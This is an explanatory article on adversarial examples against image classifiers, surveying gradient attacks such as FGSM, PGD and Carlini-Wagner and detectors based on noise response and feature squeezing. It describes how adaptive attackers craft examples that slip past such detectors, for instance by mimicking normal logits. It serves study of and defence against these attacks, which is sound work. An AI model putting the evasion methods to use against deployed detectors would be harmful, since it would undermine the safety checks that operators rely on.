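# Detecting adversarial examples by noise response and input squeezing, and how adaptive attacks defeat it

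## Adversarial examples and what a detector has to do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the textbook example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), shifting the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record made GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, label it differently. A person sees no difference between the two versions.

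*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes defences that get the model to label an altered input correctly from those that detect the alteration and refuse to label the input. Detectors are the second kind. One family of detectors disturbs the input a second time. Feature squeezing compares the model's predictions before and after simplifying an image, and the log-odds test adds random noise and measures how the class scores change. Both methods assume that the prediction will barely change for a normal image but change a lot for an adversarial one. Whether the adversarial image's prediction changes that much depends heavily on how the attacker made the input.

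### Scores and distances

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. For an image, the numbers are pixel intensities, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A neural-network classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit and written Z(x)ᵢ for class i. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck" become probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. The label is the class with the highest logit, and people read its probability as the model's confidence.

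Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and they barely change once those differences are large. The top class gets a probability of practically 100% whether its logit leads by 10 or by 20, although the larger lead is much harder to overturn. This is one reason many attacks and some detectors use logits directly.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

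The literature mostly uses three norms to measure how much an image has changed. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changed. The same change can be small in one norm and large in another. Turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives an L0 change of one pixel, but L2 and L∞ changes of 1.0, the largest L∞ change possible. Moving all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image by 8/255 gives an L∞ change of only 0.03 and an L2 change of about 1.7, but the L0 change is the whole image. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm.

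None of the three norms tracks human perception very well. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a system that fails under this well-defined restriction will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones.

### Three gradient attacks

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. An attacker can use the same method to raise the loss, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and how fast.

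The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y the correct label and x′ the adversarial example. The attack changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This crude step works because many tiny changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have average size m, the attack shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes by only ε. On MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

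Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller stride. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness. For an L∞ budget the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Proj pulls the result back inside the budget by clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss climbs and then levels off after a small number of steps. When they restarted the attack 100,000 times on the same image, the runs ended at very similar losses, so the attacker rarely needs luck.

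That procedure does not stop when the label flips. The loss keeps rising as the correct class's probability falls towards zero, so PGD keeps taking steps to increase it within the perturbation budget. Against an undefended network, it therefore tends to produce a high-confidence adversarial example, one deep inside the region that the network misclassifies.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set up the opposite problem. Their attack has no fixed budget to use up. It looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t, by minimising

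‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The left-hand term is the squared L2 size of the change. The function f measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest other logit, and the constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the optimiser changes the image too little to flip the label, and if c is too large, it flips the label with a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for a c that is just large enough, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each.

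The parameter κ (kappa) sets how large a lead the target class must have before f stops decreasing. In the basic version κ is 0, so f stops decreasing once the target class ties for the lead. This gives a minimal-distortion attack, whose examples lie right next to the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie. With a larger κ, the same algorithm produces high-confidence examples, but they require a larger change to the input.

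Measurements show the same split. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested several attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random start, produced wrong labels with an average confidence of 99.7%, compared with about 75% for the same network on ordinary photographs. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change, reached 79.6% with roughly half the L2 distortion. The gap would probably have been wider if Xu and colleagues had not tuned the attacks for high confidence where they could. One version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, tuned this way, reached 97.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Readers therefore need the value of κ to tell which kind of Carlini-Wagner example a detector faced, and papers do not always make it prominent.

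### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, wrote that researchers had turned to detecting adversarial examples because no defence had yet managed to classify them correctly. The most promising alternative to detection was adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked inputs with their correct labels. It takes a lot of computation, and the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way still classified only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. Another attraction of detection was that an operator can add a detector that works by changing the input to a classifier already in service, without altering or retraining the classifier. Refusing to classify an input can also be useful. Xu and colleagues suggest that a drone could return to base when it detects a manipulated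 input, or that an online service could identify a hostile client from its failed attempts.

Such a detector consists of a score s(x), which should be higher for adversarial inputs, and a threshold τ (tau). It flags x whenever s(x) is greater than τ. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of normal images score above it. This procedure uses no adversarial examples, which is an advantage over detectors trained on known attacks, since those may recognise only the attacks they were trained on.

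The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so either figure means little without the other. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUROC is a convenient summary, but it includes thresholds that no operator would use. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

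They also show how much the choice of attack matters. One detector, a small network attached to the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of examples from simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of normal images.

A detector with a high detection rate and a low false positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms, because most inputs are normal. Xu and colleagues report a detection rate of about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at a false positive rate of around 5%. Suppose an image service with those rates receives 1,000,000 normal images and 100 adversarial ones. The detector flags 85 of the adversarial images and 50,000 of the normal ones, so about one alarm in 589 is genuine. Cutting the false positive rate to 1%, on the generous assumption that the detection rate stays at 85%, still leaves 10,000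 false alarms and one genuine alarm in about 119. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0085%, or fewer than one normal image in ten thousand. An operator may tolerate this many false alarms if it can simply ask for another photo, but not if a person has to review each one.

### What the attacker knows

All these rates describe a detector facing a particular attacker. A threat model specifies what that attacker wants, what changes they may make, and what they know.

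The literature distinguishes attackers by what they know about the classifier and by whether they take the detector into account. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and so can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker lacks them and may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. Black-box attacks can still succeed, because adversarial examples made on a substitute model often fool the target as well. A static attacker attacks the classifier without taking the detector into account, while an adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to pass it too. An attacker can have all of the classifier's weights and still be static, as Xu and colleagues assumed in their main experiments. A detection paper that reports white-box attacks has therefore not necessarily tested its detector against an adaptive attacker.

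Carlini and Wagner tested a detector made by retraining the network with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of the examples they had made against the original network. They then ran the same attack on the retrained network, including the extra class. It succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Security researchers assume that an attacker knows how the system works. This principle, which cryptographers build on, goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 and requires a system to stay secure when only a key is secret. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. The defender may therefore draw fresh random noise for every input, as long as the attacker knows the distribution. Adding a fixed secret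 vector to the model's output is not allowed, because an attacker can work out the vector by comparing expected outputs with observed ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lets a defender hide a little more, but still requires a compelling threat model to give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model.

A detector that stops only attackers who are unaware of it has some practical worth, since many real attackers may simply run whatever tool they download. But its score against them doesn't show how well it will work once someone reads the paper describing it, whereas a defence that withstands informed attackers will also withstand unaware ones. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to unaware attackers an "absolute bare-minimum". They add that the 2017 study of detectors included such attackers only to show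 that some defences failed even against them, and that its authors regret not saying so explicitly.

### When an attack counts as a success

An attacker facing a classifier with a detector must cause a wrong label without triggering the detector. For a normal input x with correct label y, an attack succeeds if it finds an x′ within the budget ε that the model misclassifies and whose score s(x′) does not exceed τ. The undetected success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack succeeds.

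The undetected success rate can rank attacks differently from their success rate against the bare classifier. Suppose one attack flips the label on all 100 test images and the detector flags 85 of them, which gives an undetected success rate of 15%. A second attack flips only 60 labels, but the detector misses 50 of those, so its rate is 50%. The second attack is much more dangerous, although it looks weaker against the classifier alone. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), makes the related point that many evaluations fail because the attacker optimises a poor proxy for success against the whole defence. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) scores defences by a similar joint measure from the defender's side, called "robust accuracy with detection".

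An undetected success rate is meaningful only alongside the detector's false positive rate and the attacker's budget. A detector that flags every input holds the success rate at 0% but is useless, and an attacker with an unlimited budget could replace the image with a different one. Some studies set no budget and instead report the average size of the smallest successful change to each image. When an attack succeeds on every image, only that average can show whether the detector forced the attacker to make larger changes.

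## Why adversarial examples react differently to noise and smoothing

The sensitivity that feature squeezing and the log-odds test measure can arise in two ways. An attack may leave an image so close to the decision boundary that almost any disturbance pushes it back across, or it may leave the image further past the boundary, where the boundary curves around it and noise shifts its scores back towards the correct class. A linear classifier isolates the effect of distance because its boundary is flat.

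### Distance from a flat boundary

A linear classifier with two classes computes a gap g(x) = w · x + b and chooses one class when g is positive and the other when it is negative. The boundary is the flat surface where g is zero, and an input's L2 distance from it is r = |g(x)| / ‖w‖. Now add Gaussian noise η, an independent random number with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. The gap changes by w · η, which is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The label flips when this change outweighs the gap and has the opposite sign, so

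P(flip) = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula. However long the noise vector is, only its component perpendicular to the boundary can flip the label, and that component has standard deviation σ in any dimension.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.05 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale has a typical L2 length of 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.8. Suppose a normal image lies 0.2 from the decision boundary. The noise moves it about 14 times that far, but mostly in directions that don't bring it closer to the boundary. The noise component toward the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so crossing it takes a four-standard-deviation move, and the label flips only about 3 times in 100,000. A minimal-distortion adversarial example might lie 0.005 past the boundary, which is a tenth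 of a standard deviation, so its label flips about 46% of the time. With ten noisy copies of each image, the chance of at least one flip is 99.8% for the adversarial example and 0.03% for the normal image.

The same formula implies that counting flips can fail to detect high-confidence adversarial examples. An attack that pushes an image 0.2 past the boundary gives it the same flip probability as the normal image, so flip counts can't distinguish the two.

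### Random directions and the worst direction

The gap between 2.8 and 0.2 reflects a general result. A random direction in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d along any fixed direction, so random noise must be about √d times larger than an attack to reach the same flat boundary. For CIFAR-10 that factor is about 55. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) separated robustness to noise from robustness to attack for linear and quadratic classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to classifiers with curved boundaries. It also covered the cases in between, where an attacker picks the best perturbation inside a random subspace of m dimensions and needs one about √(d/m) times larger than the worst-case perturbation. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions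 therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times larger than an unrestricted attacker.

Noise travels so much further than an attack that even a slight bend in the boundary can change where the two meet. The theorem therefore comes with a condition on the curvature κ, defined as 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side at its most sharply bent point. A flat boundary has κ = 0. For each competing class whose boundary is reasonably near, the condition is

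κ · ‖r‖ ≤ (0.2 / ζ₂) · (m / d)

where ‖r‖ is the distance to that class's boundary and ζ₂ is a constant of at least 1 that depends on m and on the confidence required. For pure noise, m is 1. If the boundary is 0.2 away from a CIFAR-10 image, the formula allows it to bend no more sharply than a sphere of radius 3,072, and ζ₂ tightens this further. The whole space of images, from all black to all white, is only about 55 across. For a single random direction, then, the theorem asks for a boundary that is flat for practical purposes.

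Real networks fit the prediction well. Fawzi and colleagues measured the required perturbation for 1,000 images on each of four networks, including two for ImageNet, and compared it with √(d/m) times the worst case. The average ratio of the measured to the predicted size stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces ranging from the full space down to 1% of the dimensions. They could not compute κ in so many dimensions, so their evidence for flatness comes from two-dimensional slices of the decision boundary, which look nearly straight except where the boundaries of two classes meet.

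Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the flip formula in reverse to calculate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. If a linear model makes errors on a share μ of noisy copies of an image, the nearest error must lie at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ). An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error only 0.23 away, while the noisy copies lie about 5.5 away. To test this on neural networks, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors for each image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results were close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted.

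The flat-boundary formula fits single images less closely. In one CIFAR-10 example it predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and PGD found one at 0.159. In an ImageNet example the figures were 0.246 and 0.189, and an untargeted attack found a different wrong label at only 0.024. A network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained on MNIST did not follow the pattern, because it resisted small attacks better without making fewer errors under noise.

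These results support half of the argument for detection. Normal images tolerate noise much larger than the perturbation needed to fool the model, so an operator can add a lot of noise without raising many false alarms.

### Rounding and smoothing

A squeezer is a fixed simplification of the input, such as rounding pixel values. Rounding is not random, but it behaves much like noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the earlier analysis to several other kinds of noise, including rounding error. Reducing each pixel from 256 levels to 16 puts the levels 1/15 apart, so the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.019. If these errors act like independent noise, the flip formula gives about a 40% chance that rounding flips the label of the adversarial example at distance 0.005, and practically no chance for the normal image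 at 0.2. Because rounding gives the same result every time, repeating it does not catch the other 60%.

Smoothing, unlike random noise, can remove part of the perturbation. Suppose for simplicity that the signs of an FGSM perturbation vary without pattern from pixel to pixel, and that a squeezer replaces each pixel with the average of a block of four that includes it. In a linear model, only about a quarter of the attack's effect on the score remains, because three of the four values in each average have signs unrelated to the weight at that pixel. The photograph changes much less, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Smoothing can therefore change the classification of an example that is well past the decision boundary, unless the attacker has chosen a perturbation that is already smooth.

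Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that a disturbance, whether noise or smoothing, can flip the label only if the top logit's lead over the runner-up is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits. The lead disappears when the fall in the top logit plus the rise in another logit equals it, and the shortest change that does this moves each of the two by half the lead. With a lead of 10, a disturbance that moves the logits by less than about 7.1 cannot flip the label. A flip therefore means that the lead was small or that the logits moved a long way. An operator can read the lead from the ordinary output, but has to disturb the input to find out how far the logits move.

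Among unattacked images with similar leads, the size of the logit change identified classification errors little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515. Measuring stability was more useful for detecting attacks. Kalita and Singh scored each image by how stable its prediction stayed under six mild changes, such as a small rotation, blur or added noise. Under PGD with an L∞ budget of 2/255, this score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. A value below 0.5 means that the attacked images tended to look more confident than the clean ones. Their large leads should have made their predictions harder to flip, so their logits must have moved unusually far.

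### Why the average scores shift

A linear model cannot produce such a difference under random noise, because noise changes its logits by the same distribution of amounts wherever the input is. The mean log-odds shift is the average change under noise in the gap g(x) = Z(x)_z − Z(x)_y between the logit of another class z and that of the predicted class y. In a linear model, noise η changes g by w · η. Since η averages to zero, the mean log-odds shift is exactly zero for every input, including the example at distance 0.005 whose label flips 46% of the time. That label flips often because the input is close to the boundary, whereas a nonzero mean shift would show that the scores are not linear.

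For a smooth non-linear model and small noise, a second-order expansion gives the size of the shift:

g(x + η) ≈ g(x) + ∇g · η + ½ ηᵀHη

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of g, which describes how the slope of g changes from place to place. The middle term averages to zero as before. In the last term, the noise values for two different pixels are independent, so their product averages to zero, and each squared noise value averages to σ². Only the diagonal of H survives, leaving

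mean log-odds shift ≈ ½ σ² · tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of that diagonal. With σ = 0.05, a trace of 800 shifts the gap by one logit on average. Spread over 3,072 pixel values, that is an average second derivative of only 0.26. Slight bends in thousands of directions add up, much as thousands of tiny pixel changes add up in FGSM.

Many image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. These networks' logits are piecewise linear in the input, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the expansion does not strictly apply. The average can still shift because noise moves the image across the boundaries between linear pieces, where the slope changes.

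A shift is useful for detection only if it differs between normal and adversarial images. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) found a reason to expect this difference. Near normal CIFAR-10 images, the decision boundary was almost flat in most directions. In the few strongly curved directions, the wrong class's region mostly bulged towards the image, which makes the boundary's average curvature negative as seen from the image. A minimal-distortion attack leaves its example just inside this bulge. From there, the average curvature is positive, and a sideways step in one of the curved directions leads back to the correct class.

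Average curvature is closely tied to the noise response because, apart from one term for the direction that crosses the boundary, the trace of H equals the average curvature times the slope of g times (d − 1). Noise therefore pushes the scores of a minimal-distortion example back towards the correct class, even when no single noisy copy changes the label.

Fawzi and colleagues turned this into a detector that estimates the curvature from second derivatives in random directions. On two small CIFAR-10 networks, the sign of the average curvature distinguished normal from perturbed images with at least 93% accuracy. On ImageNet, the detector exceeded 95% accuracy on GoogLeNet with the best threshold. Picking the class with the highest positive curvature recovered the correct label for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, but only 74% on VGG-19. All these perturbations came from DeepFool. Accuracy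 dropped when the researchers doubled the perturbations and dropped again when they made them five times larger, because the method relies on the shape of the boundary right next to the image.

Newer measurements agree on the direction of the curvature. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, calculated the curvature around correctly classified test images and found that its average tends to be negative in normally trained networks. Boundaries between an image and its adversarial example were more curved than boundaries between two test images. Adversarial training made both kinds of boundary flatter. If the mean log-odds shift comes from this curvature, the signal for a noise test should be weaker on an adversarially trained network, although Paiton and colleagues did not test any detectors.

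### The adversarial cone

DeepFool examples lie close to the boundary, so the flip formula could explain their sensitivity to noise without curvature. PGD examples are a better test. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), which introduced the log-odds test, measured distances to the nearest boundary on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. On average, PGD examples were 0.37 away and normal images 0.27. Based on distance alone, noise should flip the PGD examples less often than the normal images, but it changed the PGD examples' scores more.

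They explain this with what they call an adversarial cone. Starting from a normal image, they combined steps along the adversarial perturbation with steps in random directions perpendicular to it, and recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class at each point. Averaged over many random directions, this probability is low in a cone-shaped region around the adversarial example, and the correct class surrounds that region. Moving further along the perturbation keeps the image inside the cone, while moving sideways, which is what random noise mostly does, brings it back toward the correct class.

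A perturbation found by an attack moves the network's internal features towards the wrong class, and much further than a random perturbation of about the same length does. On average, an adversarial example's distance from the original image was also only 0.075 times its distance from the nearest other image in the dataset, so if noise changes the predicted class, the original class is the most likely result.

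How completely noise restores the correct class depends on the network and the attack. In the experiments by Roth and colleagues, adding noise raised the probability of the correct class faster than that of any other class, but never made it the most probable. Classifying the noisy image would therefore have failed, so they looked at changes in the logits instead. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, found the same cone on a larger network, ResNet-56, using examples made with the Carlini-Wagner loss. There, the correct class did become the most probable within a range of noise levels.

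Adversarial examples appear to occupy large continuous regions near an image, rather than the tiny isolated pockets that the word "cone" can suggest. Paiton and colleagues collected up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close to a test image, then tried random mixtures of those directions. In most cases the boundary was only slightly further away along the mixtures than along the directions themselves. An attacker can aim for these regions, but random noise rarely reaches them, because 50 directions out of 3,072 receive only about 1.6% of the noise's squared length.

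### Misclassified points that attacks do not pick

All measurements of the cone and of the curvature around adversarial examples start from examples that a particular attack produced. PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack choose a point by its loss or its distance from the original image, not by how it responds to noise. Their examples may share a noise response because of how the attacks search.

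The attacker also has plenty of room to search elsewhere. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move a CIFAR-10 image by up to about 1.7 in L2, several times the 0.27 that separated normal images from the nearest boundary in the seven-layer network. When Ford and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through an image, an error found by PGD and an error found by random noise lay in the same connected region. The PGD error differed from the other errors in those slices only in being nearer to the original image. The cone maps are averages over random directions around the points that an attack returned, so they don't describe the rest of that region. A defender would need a guarantee covering every point within the budget to rule out a misclassified point that responds to noise like a normal image. One such guarantee is a certified radius, a distance within which the label provably cannot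 change.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that an adaptive attacker can create examples with normal confidence at a normal distance from the decision boundary. Hosseini and colleagues did so by copying the logits of normal images. The resulting examples had no cone around them and were nearly as robust to noise as the normal images.

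## Feature squeezing: comparing predictions before and after simplifying the image

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original image and on one or more simplified copies, and flags the image if the predictions differ too much. Xu and colleagues first posted the method in 2017 and presented it in February 2018 at NDSS, a computer-security conference. They observed that digital images hold more detail than a classifier needs. For example, a greyscale pixel can take 256 values, yet people can read a handwritten digit in pure black and white. An attacker can exploit the extra detail, and a squeezer removes some of it by turning many slightly different images into the same simplified one.

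### Rounding pixel values

The simplest squeezer reduces the bit depth, the number of bits that store each pixel value. For a value v between 0 and 1 and a depth of i bits, it computes

q(v) = round( v · (2ⁱ − 1) ) / (2ⁱ − 1)

At 1 bit the multiplier is 1, so every pixel becomes 0 or 1, with the cutoff at 0.5. If an attacker raises a dark pixel by 0.30, from 0.15 to 0.45, it still rounds to 0 and the change disappears. A change of 0.30 also disappears for any other pixel that starts below 0.20 or above 0.80, as most MNIST pixels do because the digits are already nearly black and white. But the same attack raises a pixel at 0.25 to 0.55, which rounds to 1, so rounding enlarges the change from 0.30 to 1.

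This squeezer did very well on MNIST against attackers who ignored it. On examples from the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, it raised the network's accuracy from 0% to 100%. With a budget of 0.4, an ordinary network behind a 1-bit filter classified 87.60% of attacked digits correctly, while a network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.3 managed 14.84%. (The adversarially trained network did better at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3.)

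Colour photographs lose too much detail at 1 bit per channel, so Xu and colleagues concentrated on 4 and 5 bits. At 4 bits the levels are 1/15 apart, or 0.067. Suppose an attacker raises pixels by 8/255, which is 0.031, or 0.47 of a level. If the original values are evenly spread, about 47% of the pixels move to the next level and the rest stay at the same level. A pixel at 0.40 rounds to 0.400 before and after the attack. A pixel at 0.42 rounds to 0.400 before and 0.467 after, so rounding more than doubles its change. The average change is 47% of 0.067, or 0.031, the same as the attacker's original change.

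At 5 bits the levels are 1/31 apart, and the same shift moves about 97% of pixels to another level. The average change is again 0.031. Rounding at these depths therefore redistributes the perturbation among pixels without reducing its average size. Rounding can still change the label through its noise-like error.

On CIFAR-10, 5-bit rounding restored the correct label for 40% of the L2 Carlini-Wagner examples aimed at the next class in the list, and 4-bit rounding restored it for 84%. Against the basic iterative method (BIM), 4-bit rounding raised accuracy only from 8% to 29%.

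### Smoothing

Median smoothing slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. A 2 by 2 window has two middle values, and Xu and colleagues take the larger one. If three neighbouring pixels are 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 and an attacker has turned the fourth white, the sorted values are 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 1, so the filter returns 0.32 and the white pixel disappears. If the attacker had turned two of the four pixels white, the filter would return 1 and the white would remain.

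Median smoothing works well against L0 attacks, which change a few pixels by a large amount. On CIFAR-10, a 2 by 2 filter raised accuracy on L0 Carlini-Wagner examples from 0% to between 85% and 88%, depending on the target class. Rounding pixel values to 4 bits reached only 7% to 10%, since it cannot undo a change that spans most of the pixel range.

The third squeezer, non-local means, replaces each small patch of the image with a weighted average of similar patches from a larger area around it. This reduces noise while keeping edges sharp, provided that similar patches exist. Xu and colleagues did not use it on MNIST, where such patches are hard to find.

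Smoothing also lowers accuracy on normal images. The 2 by 2 median filter cut the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.84% to 89.29% and the ImageNet network's from 69.70% to 65.40%. Non-local means reduced them to 91.18% and 65.40%, while 5-bit rounding lowered each by 0.3 percentage points. A detector can avoid this loss by keeping the original label for every image it accepts, but the changed predictions can cause false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the median filter changes the predictions for at least 5.5% of test images from right to wrong, so flagging every label change would exceed a 5% false positive rate with this filter alone.

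### From predictions to a score

Instead of checking whether the label changed, Xu and colleagues measure how far the whole prediction moved. If g(x) is the vector of softmax probabilities and x_k is the image after squeezer k, the score is

s(x) = maxₖ ‖g(x) − g(x_k)‖₁

The L1 norm adds up the absolute differences between the two predictions across all classes. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 before squeezing, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 after. The differences are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, so the score is 1.4. Half the score is the share of probability that has moved between classes, here 70%. Identical predictions score 0, and two fully confident predictions for different classes score 2.

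Taking the maximum score over squeezers lets an operator cover several kinds of attack, assuming at least one squeezer will undo the perturbation and produce a high score. But on a normal image, the maximum comes from whichever squeezer does the most damage, which pushes the threshold up.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold on half of their normal images, allowing at most 5% false positives, and measured detection and false positives on the other half. They did not use adversarial examples to set the threshold, but they did use them to choose the squeezers. They tried several combinations on each dataset and reported the one that detected the most adversarial examples across all the attacks, so their detection rates are probably slightly higher than they would be for an unknown attack.

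The threshold for flagging an image is 0.0029 on MNIST, because the squeezers barely affect normal digits. On CIFAR-10 it is 1.1402, so at least 57% of the probability has to move before an image is flagged. Low-confidence adversarial images can therefore pass on CIFAR-10. If the network splits its prediction evenly between the wrong class and the right one, and squeezing restores the right one with full confidence, the score is only 1.0. Xu and colleagues justified their high-confidence attack settings by arguing that low-confidence examples would be easy to reject anyway.

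The high threshold on CIFAR-10 comes almost entirely from the median filter. Used alone, 5-bit rounding would need a threshold of 0.33, non-local means 0.29 and the median filter 1.13. Combining them holds the two gentler squeezers to a threshold about four times higher than they need, and the combination detected 84.5% of adversarial images, against 83.6% for the median filter alone. Combining squeezers helped more on ImageNet (85.9% against 81.6%) and most on MNIST (98.2% for the pair against 90.3% for the 1-bit filter alone). Xu and colleagues suggest giving each squeezer its own threshold, but did not test this.

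### Eleven static attacks

For each dataset, Xu and colleagues attacked the first 100 test images the network classified correctly. Three of the attacks were untargeted: FGSM, BIM and DeepFool. The other eight were targeted and came from four methods, each aimed once at the next class in the list and once at the class the network considered least likely. These methods were the L∞, L2 and L0 versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack and the Jacobian saliency map approach (JSMA), which heavily changes the few pixels that most influence the target class. Xu and colleagues left out DeepFool on MNIST because it produced unrecognisable digits, and JSMA on ImageNet because it needed more memory than the test machine had.

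The table shows the best combination of squeezers for each dataset. Detection rates cover only examples that fooled the classifier. Paired figures are for attacks targeting the next class and the least likely class.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezers | 1-bit, 2×2 median | 5-bit, 2×2 median, non-local means | 5-bit, 2×2 median, non-local means |
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
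| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 100%, 100% | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 91.1%, 93.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
| JSMA | 100%, 100% | 83.7%, 88.5% | – |
| **All successful examples** | **98.15%** | **84.53%** | **85.94%** |
| **False positive rate** | **3.98%** | **4.93%** | **8.33%** |

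The false positive rate on ImageNet exceeded its 5% target. Each half of that dataset held only about 450 normal images, so the threshold depended on the roughly 22 highest-scoring ones, and a sample that small can easily miss the target by a few percentage points. The detector also flagged between 20% and 25% of the attacked images that had failed to fool the classifier.

### The attacks it missed

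The overall detection rate of about 85% on colour images depends on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven are Carlini-Wagner variants, which the detector nearly always caught. FGSM, the oldest and crudest attack in the set, fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 85% of images, and the detector caught only about a fifth of those. About 67% of FGSM attempts therefore fooled the network undetected, with a perturbation of 4/255 and an attacker unaware of the defence.

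Comparing two predictions does not show whether either is correct. If the perturbation still fools the network after squeezing, the network makes the same mistake twice and the score stays low. On CIFAR-10, after a 2 by 2 median filter, the network correctly classified only 38% of FGSM examples and 56% of BIM examples, compared with at least 84% of L∞ Carlini-Wagner examples.

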